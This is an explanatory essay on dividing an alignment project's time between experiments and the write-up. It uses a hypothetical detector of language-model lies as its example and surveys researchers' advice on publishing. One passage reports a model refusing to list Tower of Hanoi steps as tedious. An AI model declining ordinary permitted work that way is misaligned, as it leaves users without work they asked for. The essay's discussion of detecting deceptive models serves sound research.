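# Dividing an AI alignment project's effort between the write-up and further experiments

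## The choice between writing and experimenting within one project

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend, and how to notice when they do not. Much of it is empirical. Researchers take an existing model, train it or question it, measure what it does and report what they found. The project's output is the write-up, a paper or forum post with its figures and any code the researchers release. Time spent on the write-up is time taken from further experiments, so a team has to decide repeatedly which is worth more.

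### How a project runs

In a hypothetical project, two researchers want to detect when a language model (a program that answers questions in ordinary text) is lying. They build a detector, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the model while it answers and estimates how likely the answer is to be deceptive. They have three models to test it on, A, B and C.

The detector needs examples, so the researchers ask each model whether simple statements are true or false, instructing it to be truthful half the time and to deceive the other half. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model was told to deceive and gets the same statement right at other times. Otherwise, a model that simply didn't know the answer could be counted as lying. Real projects use similar setups. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, includes a case study that uses the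 same definition of a lie on models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families.

*How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) divides a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and "distillation". MAIA, a student alignment group at MIT, teaches newcomers nearly the same sequence. In the first weeks, our two researchers do not yet know what to ask. They read hundreds of answers, plot whatever they can and try the detector at different depths of the network. These are exploratory experiments, meant to find out what might be true or worth asking.

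After a month, the detector scores 93% on model A, 90% on B and 64% on C, on a test set of half lies and half honest answers, where guessing would score 50%. The team settles on a claim, a specific statement that they will ask readers of the write-up to believe, and turns to confirmatory experiments, which test or strengthen that claim. In the last stage, distillation, the researchers reduce everything they found to a few claims, each with its evidence, and explain them. In practice the order is looser, since a team may return to exploring if they can't make sense of a result while drafting.

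### What competes for the hours

With those three scores in hand, the researchers could go on experimenting for months. The candidates are:

- New questions. Why does the detector do so badly on C? Would it catch a lie that nobody had told the model to tell? Either question might turn into a second project.
- Baselines. A baseline is the simpler or standard method against which a new one has to prove itself. Here it could be a second language model that just reads each answer and judges whether it is a lie. If that scores 94%, the detector's 93% is much less interesting.
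- Ablations. The detector combines readings from several depths of the network. An ablation removes one part of a method to see whether that part matters, and a single depth might do as well as all of them.
- Repeats, on fresh samples, other kinds of lie or other models. These can cost more than they seem to. The researchers behind *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* wanted to test their detectors on three further types of lie, but the dataset they used had all three only for Llama. It had one for Gemma and the other two for Mistral and Qwen.
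- Larger models. These need more compute, meaning processor time, mostly on graphics chips. How lie detectors fare as models grow is the whole subject of *Did you lie?* (2026); for our team it is one line on a to-do list.

The first step in the write-up is choosing the claims. "The detector works" is too vague, because it doesn't specify which models, which lies, or what the detector is compared with. The researchers could claim that it catches instructed lies on models A and B, or that it works on language models in general. As Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) points out, the broader claim makes a more interesting paper but needs stronger evidence. The choice of claim therefore determines how many more experiments the project needs. The general claim would require testing many more models, while the narrow one might require no further runs.

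Someone has to draft the text and make figures that a stranger can read. The researchers need feedback from people outside the project, who will be confused by terms the researchers stopped noticing early on. If they release the code, it should run on other machines and come with instructions. The remaining work is polish, which means improving the clarity of a draft whose claims and evidence are settled. Polishing can continue indefinitely, which is one reason people distrust it.

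Some tasks count as both writing and experimenting. Before the 93% goes into the abstract, one researcher rebuilds the test from scratch without looking at the other's code. This is an experiment, since it uses compute and could overturn the result, but it is done now because readers are about to rely on the number. Drafting also leads to new experiments. Suppose that, while writing a figure caption, the researchers notice that the lies in their test set are longer than the honest answers. The detector may have learned to measure length, so they have to run a check they had not planned. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez (2024) estimates that a paper for the preprint server arXiv takes two to four weeks or more, partly because authors discover missing experiments along the way. The number of hours a team reports spending on writing therefore depends on whether it includes such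 checks.

Two researchers deciding what to work on next can compare the marginal value of writing and experiments, which is what one more hour on each would add given the hours already spent on it. Knowing which matters more in general does not help them decide. The first few hours on a baseline may refute the main claim, while a fifth ablation will probably change nobody's mind. Similarly, an abstract that nobody outside the team can follow is worth another hour, but a tenth rewrite adds little.

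Who does the work also matters, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose one of a project's two researchers is better at both coding and writing, and is also the only one who can repair the training code. The other should write the draft, even if it comes out a little worse, because the experiments lose less when that person spends time writing.

### Forum post, preprint and conference paper

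How many hours the write-up takes depends a good deal on its form.

A post on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or a similar site has no set length or peer review, and its authors can publish it the day they finish it. Readers respond in the comments, where an objection may appear within hours or not at all. LessWrong also runs a yearly review to pick out the posts that have lasted best, but only after a long delay. Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, from February 2024, became eligible only at the end of 2025. For our team, a post could be a few pages with the three scores, the main baseline and a frank paragraph about model C.

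A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on arXiv, before or without peer review. Unlike a conference paper, it has no page limit, but readers still expect methods, references and enough detail to repeat the work. Moderators check that a submission is suitable scholarly work but do not peer-review it. According to arXiv's *Availability of submissions*, a paper submitted before 2 p.m. Eastern time from Monday to Thursday normally appears that evening, unless moderation delays it.

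Moderation has become a bigger source of delay in posting to arXiv. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, against 20,569 two years earlier, and announces tighter limits for all submitters from 1 October. *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the limits as two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. It also reports a warning from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, that many weak papers from a few authors were delaying good ones by days to weeks. A team that must have a public link by a certain date now needs to allow extra time for moderation.

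A conference paper takes the most work. Machine learning research is published mainly at large annual conferences, such as NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). NeurIPS allowed nine pages in 2026, including figures, and refused to review longer papers. ICLR's limit for its 2027 meeting is also nine pages, rising to ten once the discussion with reviewers begins. Authors may add appendices of any length, but reviewers need not read them, so everything essential to the argument has to fit in the nine pages. Reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names during review. Authors must also include a statement on their use of AI.

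Conference decisions take months. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set the submission deadline at 6 May and notification at 24 September, twenty weeks later. For ICLR 2027 the dates are 25 September and 16 December, a little under twelve weeks apart. Authors have to work during part of that time. ICLR's reviews came out on 5 November, and authors then had two weeks to answer them and revise the paper, which often meant running new experiments. A team in which someone has already published at a recognised venue must also supply a reviewer for at least three other papers. Workshops, the smaller meetings attached to a conference, decide faster. NeurIPS suggested 29 August for workshop submissions in 2026 and required decisions by 29 September.

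ICLR's organisers also tell authors, in their call for papers, to keep working and submit the next year if they are unsure whether they have done enough work or whether everything in the paper is correct. Every submission, even a rejected one, stays public under its authors' names, so submitting too early has a lasting downside.

The same detector result might begin as a post, grow into a preprint and reach a conference months later. ICLR, for example, accepts work that has already appeared on arXiv or at a workshop without published proceedings. At each step, the team has to decide whether the next version is worth the extra hours. Researchers disagree about which readers a write-up should serve.

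### Where researchers face the choice

In a fellowship such as MATS, which pairs newer researchers with experienced mentors, the project lasts about three months and ends on a fixed date. If a first paper takes four weeks to write, which is within Perez's range, the write-up takes about a third of the fellowship before any further experiments. Mentors' time is also limited. By default, Perez meets weekly with junior collaborators outside the AI company Anthropic and gets written updates from them after each full day of work. A fellow who submitted to ICLR in the last week of the fellowship would wait almost three months for a decision, and the reviews would arrive after the team had dispersed.

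Students in a university group fit research around courses and examinations, so a month may include only a few full days of work. They also often lack a publication record. If no author of a paper has published at a recognised venue, ICLR 2027 allows each of them only one such submission. A team in this position with two half-finished results has to pick one or send the other elsewhere.

An independent researcher sets their own timetable and usually has to find money for compute. First-time arXiv submitters also need an endorsement from an established author, as The Next Web reported. With no colleagues nearby to read the draft, an independent researcher has to email people for feedback and wait for replies, while a laboratory employee can get feedback over lunch. Independent researchers can still collaborate, though. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (2025), Hughes and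 Perez describe tools that an independent researcher and a laboratory researcher used together. They also released two code repositories so that others could skip some of the set-up.

Researchers at a company laboratory tend to have more compute and more colleagues who already understand the problem. For readers among those colleagues, a running document of plots and observations may be enough, and Perez keeps one while experiments are still going. Writing a public paper is then a separate decision. If the colleagues who would use the lie detector already have the code and the scores, the weeks spent explaining it to outsiders have to be justified by what outsiders do with it.

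### The paper as the product

Some researchers describe the paper or post as the product of a project, meaning that the project's value lies in what its readers can learn and use. An experiment that never reaches a reader may still have taught the team something or helped it avoid a mistake, but it is of no use to anyone else. Nanda says that research matters only if people read it, understand it and build on it.

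An engineer at another organisation who is deciding whether to install the lie detector would want to know how often it flags an honest answer as a lie, whether it works better than simply asking another model, and what went wrong on C. Working code would also help. A fourth model on which the detector scores 91% would be nice to have, but if the write-up does not yet give the false positive rate, the next hour should go to adding it.

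Treating the write-up as the product also means planning backward from the deadline. Suppose the two researchers want to release a preprint at the end of twelve weeks. Outside readers need a week with the draft and the researchers need a few days to respond, so the draft must be complete by the end of week ten. To write it in two weeks, they need settled claims, the main baseline and a rechecked key result by the end of week eight. That leaves perhaps five weeks for exploring and three for confirming. In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026) describes starting to write even earlier, often drafting the best conclusion he could hope for before doing the research.

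Backward planning works less well in the first weeks, when there is no claim to plan back from. If our researchers had fixed their conclusion on day one, they might have left out model C as a nuisance, though its failure could be the most useful thing they found. Nanda warns that aiming for conference acceptance from the start can distort the choice of research questions. A sensible version of backward planning is to keep a reader in mind and reserve time to write for them, while leaving the conclusion open.

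Several kinds of evidence bear on how to divide the hours, and each is limited. Experienced researchers can describe what worked for them, but they don't repeat the same project with a different split to compare the results. A calculation makes the trade-off exact, but its accuracy depends on guessed inputs. Experiments can isolate the effect of clear writing on readers, though often with texts very different from alignment research. Citation counts reflect fame and fashion as well as clarity. Surveys and time records show how researchers divided their time, which may not have been the best division. Project histories provide detail, but mostly about finished projects.

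## What alignment researchers advise about when to stop and write

Several researchers have published the advice they give the people they supervise about when to stop experimenting and write. Neel Nanda gives some of the most detailed advice in two guides, one on the research process (April 2025) and one on writing papers (May 2025). He has supervised more than twenty papers and works mostly on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes internally.

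### Nanda's stages and his test for starting

*How I Think About My Research Process* divides research into four stages, each with its own goal. In ideation, researchers choose a problem, which can be quick if a mentor supplies one. In exploration, they try to gain information, so they should keep asking how much they are learning per unit of time. Understanding starts when they can write down a specific hypothesis and have some idea of what evidence would count for or against it, and the goal is to convince themselves. Distillation starts once they are fairly convinced, and the goal is to communicate the findings to others concisely and rigorously.

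The standard of proof rises between the last two stages. Our two researchers may believe in their lie detector because they have read hundreds of answers and watched the scores hold up through many small changes to the code, but a stranger hasn't seen any of that. Nanda therefore includes sanity checks, statistical robustness, strong baselines and another search for alternative explanations in distillation. So a team spends part of distillation running confirmatory experiments.

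In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda recommends one to three specific claims per paper, all on one theme, because readers rarely remember more than a few sentences. If writers don't choose which details to leave out, readers will forget some anyway, perhaps including the most important one. His own paper on grokking, a sudden jump in performance that some small networks show during training, made two claims. One was that his team had worked out the whole algorithm a tiny network used for modular addition, and the other was that the network had built that algorithm gradually, well before the jump. He says the paper was more like two papers squeezed into one page limit.

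Stronger claims also need more evidence. A team needs only one trustworthy example to claim that something happens at least once, but it needs results from many settings to claim that it happens generally. With evidence in between, it can say the results are suggestive. If our researchers trust the 64% on model C, they could already write that this kind of detector does badly on at least one model.

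To decide when to start writing, Nanda suggests five steps:

1. List what the project has taught you.
2. Go over the list carefully, if possible with someone else.
3. Ask how comfortable you would be defending the claim that you have real, positive evidence for each item.
4. Think about why other people might care.
5. Look for the parts that were hard to do, and for anything exciting.

None of the steps requires the experiments to be finished. Projects rarely feel finished, in his experience, and researchers can start once they have learned something they could make clear to someone else. Suppose our team lists six items. At the third step, they cross out two hunches about why the detector works best in the middle of the network, because they have only looked at a few plots. At the fourth, a colleague shows little interest in the 93% but asks three questions about model C, which suggests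 that the paper might be about model C.

Nanda admits that beginners find this judgement hard and suggests they ask someone more experienced. They can also pick a first project whose story is obvious from the start, such as showing that a new method beats the best existing one on a specific measure.

Before the team writes the paper, Nanda wants it to check that its evidence is correct, since he thinks many published papers are false or badly misleading. The critical experiments need the most care, and ideally the team would reimplement them in a different way. He would like authors to verify every experiment worth mentioning, or at least 75% of them. If the detector paper reports twelve experiments, the team should recheck at least nine, which must include the test behind the 93%.

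The advice in both guides is to start distilling about a month before a conference deadline. Because this is a fixed length of time, it takes up a far larger share of a fellowship than of a year-long project. Experiments continue during that month. Besides the baselines and robustness checks, Nanda suggests that authors use what they now know to run a more decisive test, or repeat the main one on more models, if they have the time and resources. Our researchers' twelve-week plan is slightly ahead of his schedule.

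Nanda gives two main reasons for taking the write-up this seriously, and they justify different kinds of writing. The first is that unread work has no effect. This justifies spending time on whatever readers see first, though that time is wasted if nobody reads the work. The second is that drafting exposes gaps in the argument and missing experiments. He says he has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up. A rough draft is enough to find these problems, even if only the team sees it, and writing it early leaves more time to run the missing experiments.

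Nanda thinks some people undervalue the write-up and others overvalue it. Some see it as time taken from real research and leave it until the last minute, while others aim for an accepted conference paper from the start. One person can make both mistakes, for example by spending eleven weeks on experiments chosen to please reviewers and then writing the whole paper in four days.

### When polish is worth the time

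The two guides seem to disagree about polish. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda says that a write-up doesn't need to be polished, as long as it clearly presents evidence strong enough to inform someone's opinion. He calls writing it a great use of time, "at least for the first draft". In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, he tells authors to spend a lot of time going over the first draft repeatedly to cut and tighten the text and improve the figures.

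The guides' remarks mostly cover different hours of work, which resolves most of the conflict between them. Both guides support spending time on a complete rough draft. Both also support finding out what outsiders misunderstand and fixing it, because evidence that readers can't follow doesn't meet the first guide's condition. Some of that work goes beyond polish, since a reader's misunderstanding often leads the authors to discover that they had never decided exactly what they were claiming.

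In the second guide, Nanda also advises polishing some parts more than others. He wants a highly polished abstract, since many people stop there, and suggests spending as much time on it as on the introduction, on the figures, or on everything else combined. He says authors need not feel obliged to put real effort into polishing appendices, which few people read. He suggests preparing the code for release "if you have time".

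The remaining conflict is over time spent improving a main text that outside readers already understand, which Nanda treats as optional in his first remark and recommends in his second. The most likely explanation is that he had different documents in mind, since the first guide covers blog posts, preprints and conference papers, and the second is about papers. He doesn't say when to stop editing, so a team has to set its own limit. It could reasonably stop when a new reader can state the claims, and the main evidence for each, without help.

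Authors can also save some of these hours by getting feedback before they write full prose. Nanda advises them to start with a few bullet points, expand those into an outline of the introduction and then of the whole paper, draft the figures, and only then write full paragraphs, getting feedback at every step. He finds it much faster to comment on an outline than on eight pages of dense prose. If a mentor objects to a claim, it is also quicker to cut from an outline than from a full draft.

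### Where Carlini asks for more experiments

Nicholas Carlini, who works on the security of machine learning systems, has won several best paper awards. In his March 2026 essay on how to win one, he agrees with Nanda that a paper needs focus, but is stricter about it. He says a paper should have exactly one idea, and every experiment and figure should connect to it. He writes the idea down well before he starts on the text. If the authors can't find a good title, he takes that as a sign that they are trying to do more than one thing in the paper. His limit of one idea is closer to Nanda's three claims than it seems, because Carlini allows several experiments and extensions in support of the idea, and Nanda's claims have to share a theme.

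Carlini and Nanda also warn against running every experiment that comes to mind. Carlini points out that a team that tried to would never do anything else, and that readers would lose track of the point. Nanda prefers one compelling experiment to many mediocre ones.

Nanda and Carlini differ on how to handle a claim that is true but weak. Suppose the lie detector sometimes catches lies that nobody told the model to tell. On Nanda's scale of claims, the team can write "sometimes", say clearly that the evidence is tentative, and move on. Carlini says he has more than once worked for several hours just to strengthen a "sometimes" to a "usually". He also wants researchers to repeat trials, control for confounders (other factors that could produce the same result), and run experiments in advance to answer any question a sceptical reader might ask.

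Carlini also says authors should leave no obvious improvement undone. If a method clearly applies to another domain, they should apply it there, and if many readers will raise the same criticism, they should address it. He thinks it's good to leave smaller questions open, because they give other researchers a way into the topic. The failure on model C is the kind of problem he would want us to address, because nearly everyone who sees the three scores will ask about it. We can leave it to others to test whether the detector also works in Portuguese.

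This standard is hard to apply because what counts as obvious depends on the reader, and it could justify another month of work on almost any project. Carlini has abandoned most of the projects he started and applies the standard to those that remain. A fellow with one project and a fixed end date can't be that selective, and might spend the extra hours on a result that Carlini would have dropped early. Carlini's advice is also about making a paper exceptional, while Nanda's is mostly about making one sound and readable.

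The two have similar views on prose. Carlini often rewrites an abstract four or five times. He listens to his drafts through text-to-speech software to catch sentences that could mislead, and he wants every figure to make sense without the surrounding text. But he limits proofreading because it takes time from more important things, and readers forgive an occasional typo.

Carlini often drafts a best-case conclusion before doing the research, to test whether the project is worth pursuing. He imagines that every experiment has turned out as he hoped and asks what he could then say. If the conclusion could only restate the results, he drops the idea. Half an hour of writing at this stage can save months of experiments.

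### Perez's 5% for communication

Ethan Perez, who supervises alignment research at Anthropic and outside it, seems at first to value writing much less. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* lists what his strong collaborators do well, with rough weights: 70% for getting ideas to work quickly (45 points for speed of implementation and 25 for the ability to make things work), 20% for setting the project's direction, 5% for communicating ideas clearly, and 5% for things like being a good teammate.

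Perez's weights rank qualities in a collaborator, and they don't imply that writing deserves 5% of a project's time. The communication he describes consists of chat messages, plots and live presentations of results, with no mention of papers. Elsewhere in the post he allows several weeks for a paper, and he requires his collaborators to read his page of writing tips for any paper on which he is the main supervisor. He also says that the weights vary with a person's role. They apply to highly experimental work on language models but not to interpretability, which is Nanda's field. The post dates from when GPT-4 was a large, slow model that researchers tried to avoid using, so the weight on implementation speed may be out of date.

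Still, Perez leans towards experiments. He says that the execution phase takes up the vast majority of a project, and he wants something running almost all the time. He advises keeping frequent experiments under about sixteen hours, so that a researcher can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and spend the day preparing the next. During a long run, he would have the researcher start other experiments in parallel or implement the next one, which takes up waiting time that could have gone to the write-up.

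He does recommend keeping a running document of plots and observations throughout the project. He doesn't think it needs much time, though the amount depends on how many people will read it and what they already know. A team that keeps one has much of the material for Nanda's first step, listing what it has learned, before it decides to start the write-up.

### How many times to ask why

In April 2026, a researcher who posts on LessWrong as LawrenceC completed a series on common advice to junior collaborators. The advice is to do quick sanity checks, say precisely what you want to say, and ask why one more time. LawrenceC also describes what taking each piece of advice too far looks like, which few other guides do.

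The first post, *My most common advice for junior researchers*, includes an example of how little effort a useful check can take. A language model scores zero on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when asked to write out every step for ten discs. In the response LawrenceC shows, the model demonstrates that it knows the method but declines to write out the steps, calling the task tedious and error-prone. Anyone who read a few answers would notice this, but someone who saw only the score could easily conclude that the model can't solve the puzzle. LawrenceC has also been involved in research where the model's reasoning was switched off by accident.

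Taken too far, these checks stop being quick. A researcher sits down for a five-minute spot check and three hours later is building a system to classify every variable they can think of. Our team should read twenty of the answers that the detector got wrong, and doesn't need to build a second detector to sort them.

The third post, LawrenceC (2026), *Common advice #3: Asking why one more time*, comes closest to a stopping rule for experiments. Most of LawrenceC's collaborators can explain why their main result came out as it did, but fewer can explain why that explanation holds. Our researchers might first ask why the detector fails on model C, and find that C represents its lies differently inside the network. They would then ask why C does this when A and B do not.

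Each answer raises several new questions, so a team that keeps going will never publish. LawrenceC's rule is to go exactly one level deeper than you would by default, which in practice means about two levels for a blog post and three for the core ideas of a paper the team hopes to build on. At any level, the questions to pursue are those where an unexpected answer would change the main conclusion. The claim about A and B still holds if C differs because of its training. But if C differs because its lies are shorter, the detector may have been measuring length, and the team has to find out before publishing.

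This gives researchers a way to choose between running another experiment and writing, although they have to guess in advance which answers would matter. LawrenceC offers no method for making that guess and calls it a much harder skill to teach.

### Writing before the research

Before alignment researchers advised writing early, Simon Peyton Jones, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, taught the idea to researchers in general. In his recorded talk, *How to Write a Great Research Paper*, he says the usual plan is to have an idea, spend months on the research and write the paper in the last two weeks before the deadline, and he calls this a bad plan. In the slides for the talk (Peyton Jones, 2015), he recommends having the idea, writing the paper and then doing the research.

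Peyton Jones recommends writing early because it forces authors to be clear, shows them what they don't understand, and gives other people something to criticise while the work can still change. In the abstract for his talk, he describes writing as a way to do research as well as report it. He expects authors to know their central idea by the time they finish writing, but not necessarily when they begin.

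For an experimental team, the most practical part of Peyton Jones's advice is about contributions. He has authors list their contributions first, making each one specific enough that somebody could refute it, and then find evidence for every item. "We study the properties of our detector" would fail his test, but "On models A and B, our detector catches more lies than a second language model that reads the answers" would pass. To support that claim, the researchers next need to run the second model as a baseline. If they write the list in week three, they can use it to plan their experiments.

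His examples come from programming languages, where a researcher may work out much of a design or a proof on the page. In an experimental project, an early draft can show which results the argument needs and which terms are still vague, but it can't show how the detector will score on model C, so the results section has to stay empty.

An early draft can also make a team attached to its story. Nanda warns that authors looking for a good narrative are tempted to ignore results that contradict it. He advises tracking which results came before the authors formed a claim and which came after, because a correct prediction is better evidence than an explanation invented afterwards. A dated early draft would provide that record. But a correct prediction can still mislead. In one project on how small networks learn mathematical operations, Nanda predicted which algorithm the network would use before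 the key evidence came in. The evidence matched his prediction and he felt very confident, but later work found that the network was doing something else.

These researchers disagree less about timing than they appear to, because they mean different things by "writing". Carlini's conclusion and Peyton Jones's list of contributions take up a page or less, so a team can write them before the first experiment and discard them without much loss. Nanda's month is for turning a finished argument into something strangers can read. A team that wrote eight pages of careful prose in week two would probably have to rewrite most of them.

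### How far to trust the advice

All of these people are successful, so their advice describes what successful researchers believe they do. Other researchers may have spent as many hours turning "sometimes" into "usually" and won nothing. Carlini says that whether a particular paper wins an award is mostly luck, and reviewers rejected most of his award-winning papers at least once. Nanda says his advice describes an ideal that he doesn't claim to follow himself, especially in blog posts. His record as a supervisor is therefore only weak evidence that the full procedure works.

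Mentors also write about the mistakes they keep seeing, mostly in beginners' work, so a mentor whose students neglect writing will tell everyone to write more. *(Lawrence's) Reflections on Research*, another collection of advice posts from LessWrong, warns that "the law of equal and opposite advice" applies to its posts, meaning that for most advice, some people need to hear the reverse. A perfectionist who keeps redrafting an abstract should probably follow Carlini's advice on proofreading rather than Nanda's on editing.

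A mentor could test the one-month rule by having half of a group of fellows start distilling six weeks before the deadline and the other half two weeks before, then asking outside researchers to judge the papers. None of the advisers reports such a comparison, so there is no way to tell whether a month is better than three weeks or six.

The testimony is more convincing about what happens during a project. Nanda and Perez both report that drafting reveals missing experiments, which a supervisor can see happen many times. Their agreement counts for a little less because both work in the same small field and post on the same forum. But Peyton Jones, who works in a different part of computer science, also says that writing shows researchers what they haven't understood. This is a good reason to write a rough draft while there is still time to act on what it reveals, though it isn't evidence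 of how long a team should spend on the final version.

### Signs that a project needs an experiment or a draft

From this advice, a team can put together some signs to look for. Another experiment is probably worth more than another hour of writing when:

- Nobody has checked a key result. The team should rerun it by a different route or at least read a sample of the raw outputs. This is more urgent if the result could be noise. Nanda quotes a study of 103 attempts to replicate findings in psychology, in which 74% of the findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less held up, against 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.) When researchers have been exploring many hypotheses, he would be sceptical of anything above 0.001.
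- The paper lacks a strong baseline. A weak one doesn't settle the matter, because researchers naturally put more effort into tuning their own method than the dull alternative. If our team spent a month on the detector and ten minutes on the prompt for the rival model, the comparison says little about which is better.
- A rival explanation is still alive and would change the main claim if it were true. The possibility that the detector measures the length of an answer is one of these.
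- Most readers will ask the same question and a short experiment would answer it. This is Carlini's standard, and a team with little time can limit it to questions that take a day or two.

The write-up probably needs the next hour when:

- New results no longer change the claims. If the last three experiments each added a row to a table and left the abstract as it was, a fourth will probably do the same.
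- Listeners can't repeat the point. Nanda suggests describing the work aloud to someone and asking them to say it back. If they come back with a different claim, or with a list of experiments and no claim, more data won't help.
- The authors can't state the point either. They may have two papers, or a pile of results that they haven't yet thought through, and trying to write one sentence is a quick way to find out which.
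- The remaining questions are interesting, but no answer to them would alter the conclusion. They can go in a paragraph on future work.
- A month or less remains before the deadline and there is no complete outline.

A project often shows signs of both kinds. If the 93% is unchecked and the abstract is also confusing, the researchers should check the 93% first, since a better abstract doesn't help if the result is false. But if they can't agree on what the 93% is supposed to show, they should spend an hour writing the claim down before anyone reruns the test, because they don't yet know which test to run.

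## The dispute over which readers a write-up should serve

Some alignment researchers think they should seldom write papers, because the people who can use their results will happily read a forum post. Others think this habit keeps outsiders from finding good work and also lets bad work escape criticism. The dispute affects how a team should divide its hours, because the time a write-up takes depends largely on who will read it.

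Our researchers could tell a colleague about the lie detector in half a page, with three scores, one plot and a note that it fails on model C for unknown reasons. The colleague already knows what an instructed lie is and why anyone would look for one inside a network, but a machine learning researcher who works on translation probably doesn't. That reader needs definitions, a reason to care, an account of earlier lie detectors and a comparison with the method most people would try first. Conference reviewers want all of that in nine pages, along with an argument that the result is new.

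Policymakers want a shorter document, but it may take just as long to prepare. The 93% figure would mislead an official deciding whether auditors should rely on detectors like this one, because half the answers in the test were lies. If only one answer in a hundred is a lie, and the detector is right 93% of the time on both lies and honest answers, out of 10,000 answers it catches 93 of the 100 lies and wrongly flags 693 of the 9,900 honest answers. Roughly seven in eight flagged answers are therefore honest. The official needs a plain explanation of this, which the researchers can't write until they have measured the error rates for lies and honest answers separately.

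### Krueger's case for academic readers

In March 2023 David Krueger, then an assistant professor at Cambridge, posted *Publish or Perish* on LessWrong. It is a short, stylised account of conversations with safety researchers who worked outside both the universities and the companies building large models. Krueger tells them to write up their work properly and try to publish it in machine learning venues. They answer that this is a lot of work and that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. He points to the people they don't know, some of whom may have useful expertise, and to the growing interest in alignment among machine learning researchers. They say they don't know how to write such papers, and he tells them to learn or hire someone. When they say that nobody has the time or wants to do it, he concludes that funders should require legible output, meaning work that outsiders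 can read and judge, as a condition of funding.

Krueger also suggests, more cynically, that not publishing protects researchers from competition, since newcomers to the area have to come and talk to them. Several commenters disagreed. One pointed out that anyone can follow a link to a forum post, while many journals charge for access. Another suggested that researchers find academic formatting boring, so they may persuade themselves that it takes more work than it does. This seems more plausible than a deliberate attempt to avoid competition, and if it's right, researchers probably overestimate how much work a paper takes.

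Another commenter had shown forum posts to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others found too little code or mathematics to tell whether the work was even wrong. A commenter who had gone from academia into mainstream machine learning research disliked academic style and thought conference reviewing was atrocious, but often found research on LessWrong even harder to understand. These anecdotes come from people who mostly agreed with Krueger, but our team could check its own draft for the same fault by asking a stranger what the post claims.

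### The replies from Byrnes and Manheim

Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist and focuses on brain algorithms, had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it when he replied to Krueger. He accepted that papers might have been worthwhile for the people Krueger had spoken to, but objected to the general rule. Funders who push everyone towards conferences are assuming that nearly everyone puts too little effort into publishing, and Byrnes saw a strong incentive to put in too much. Researchers get grants, jobs and status from easily recognised signs of progress, so they already have a reason to neglect progress itself. Academics complain constantly about colleagues who oversell results, chase fashionable topics or split one finding into several papers.

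Byrnes distinguished three activities: figuring things out, explaining them to people already worried about AI risk, and explaining them to the machine learning community. He thought the third deserved some effort, but that safety researchers in computer science departments were already doing it all the time and good ideas would spread through them. He estimated that, for some people and projects, getting results into a machine learning conference would at least halve the time left for the other two. The loss would be greater if the prospect of a conference changed which question they worked on. He thought a post that avoided insider jargon would be about as likely to reach machine learning researchers as a conference paper, and would take far less time.

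David Manheim, who writes for both peer-reviewed outlets and forums, thought this was the wrong calculation. Publication is a public good, since most of the benefit goes to people other than the author. An author who weighs only their own effort and benefit will skip many papers that would have been worth writing for the field as a whole. Manheim also doubted that researchers can always tell when they are making progress. Work that feels like progress may repeat something the author has never read, or contain gaps that a reviewer would find at once. And people who have never written a reviewed paper may never develop the skills to do so, which leaves them poorly placed to judge whether one is worth writing.

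They agreed more about preprints. Byrnes said that authors who want the style and citability of an academic paper can post one on arXiv in much less time than peer review takes, and that this is sometimes a great choice. Manheim fully endorsed starting with arXiv but regretted the lack of feedback. He suggested also submitting the preprint to a journal, then deciding whether to finish the process once the reviews arrived.

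Commenters then disagreed about how much work an arXiv paper takes. One believed that arXiv's moderators did not want forum posts without considerable extra work. Someone who had recommended arXiv in an earlier post replied that some forum posts already look like papers, and that submitting one of those can take less than an hour. Manheim had worked on converting two posts, including one about Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it). Both needed significant rewriting and expansion, and he thought the effort was clearly worthwhile. Given arXiv's tighter limits and slower moderation, our team shouldn't plan on a submission taking only an hour.

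### Which benefits the public-good argument counts

Manheim is right that an author's interests can differ from the field's. *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists* (2025) models a similar gap mathematically. A scientist who knows that journals favour certain results can allow for this when she reads, so in some special circumstances she has no reason to spend time reducing the bias, even though science as a whole may need her to.

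But a forum post is also a public good, and so is the research Byrnes would do with the time he saved. The argument is a good reason for our researchers to publish the detector results somewhere. It supports a conference paper over a post only if the paper would reach people the post would miss and those people would do something useful with it.

Byrnes has reached some outsiders with posts alone. He writes some posts specifically for neuroscientists, assuming only background they are likely to have. When he discusses a neuroscientist's work, he sometimes emails them for comments before publishing, and he looks for excuses to contact the few whose work matters most to him. He is confident that more neuroscientists know his ideas than if he had spent the same time on peer-reviewed papers. One researcher told him that he might be the first person to have read their published paper in detail,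 apart from the referees and the researcher's close collaborators. Manheim replied that Byrnes is unusually proactive and has a PhD, and that early-career researchers without either advantage struggle to be taken seriously. A post takes less time to write than a paper, but its author may have to use some of the time saved to find readers for it.

The claim that a conference paper can halve the research is harder to assess, because Byrnes gave it as a guess about some projects, with no record of hours. The loss depends heavily on the project's length. Suppose a post takes our team one week, while a conference paper takes four weeks to write and two more for formatting and answering reviewers. In a twelve-week fellowship, that leaves eleven weeks of research with the post and six with the paper, close to his factor of two. In a year-long project, it leaves 51 weeks or 46, a loss of about a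 tenth. Both comparisons overstate the loss somewhat, since the team would use part of the writing time to run missing experiments that it should have run anyway.

### Costs of clarity and costs of peer review

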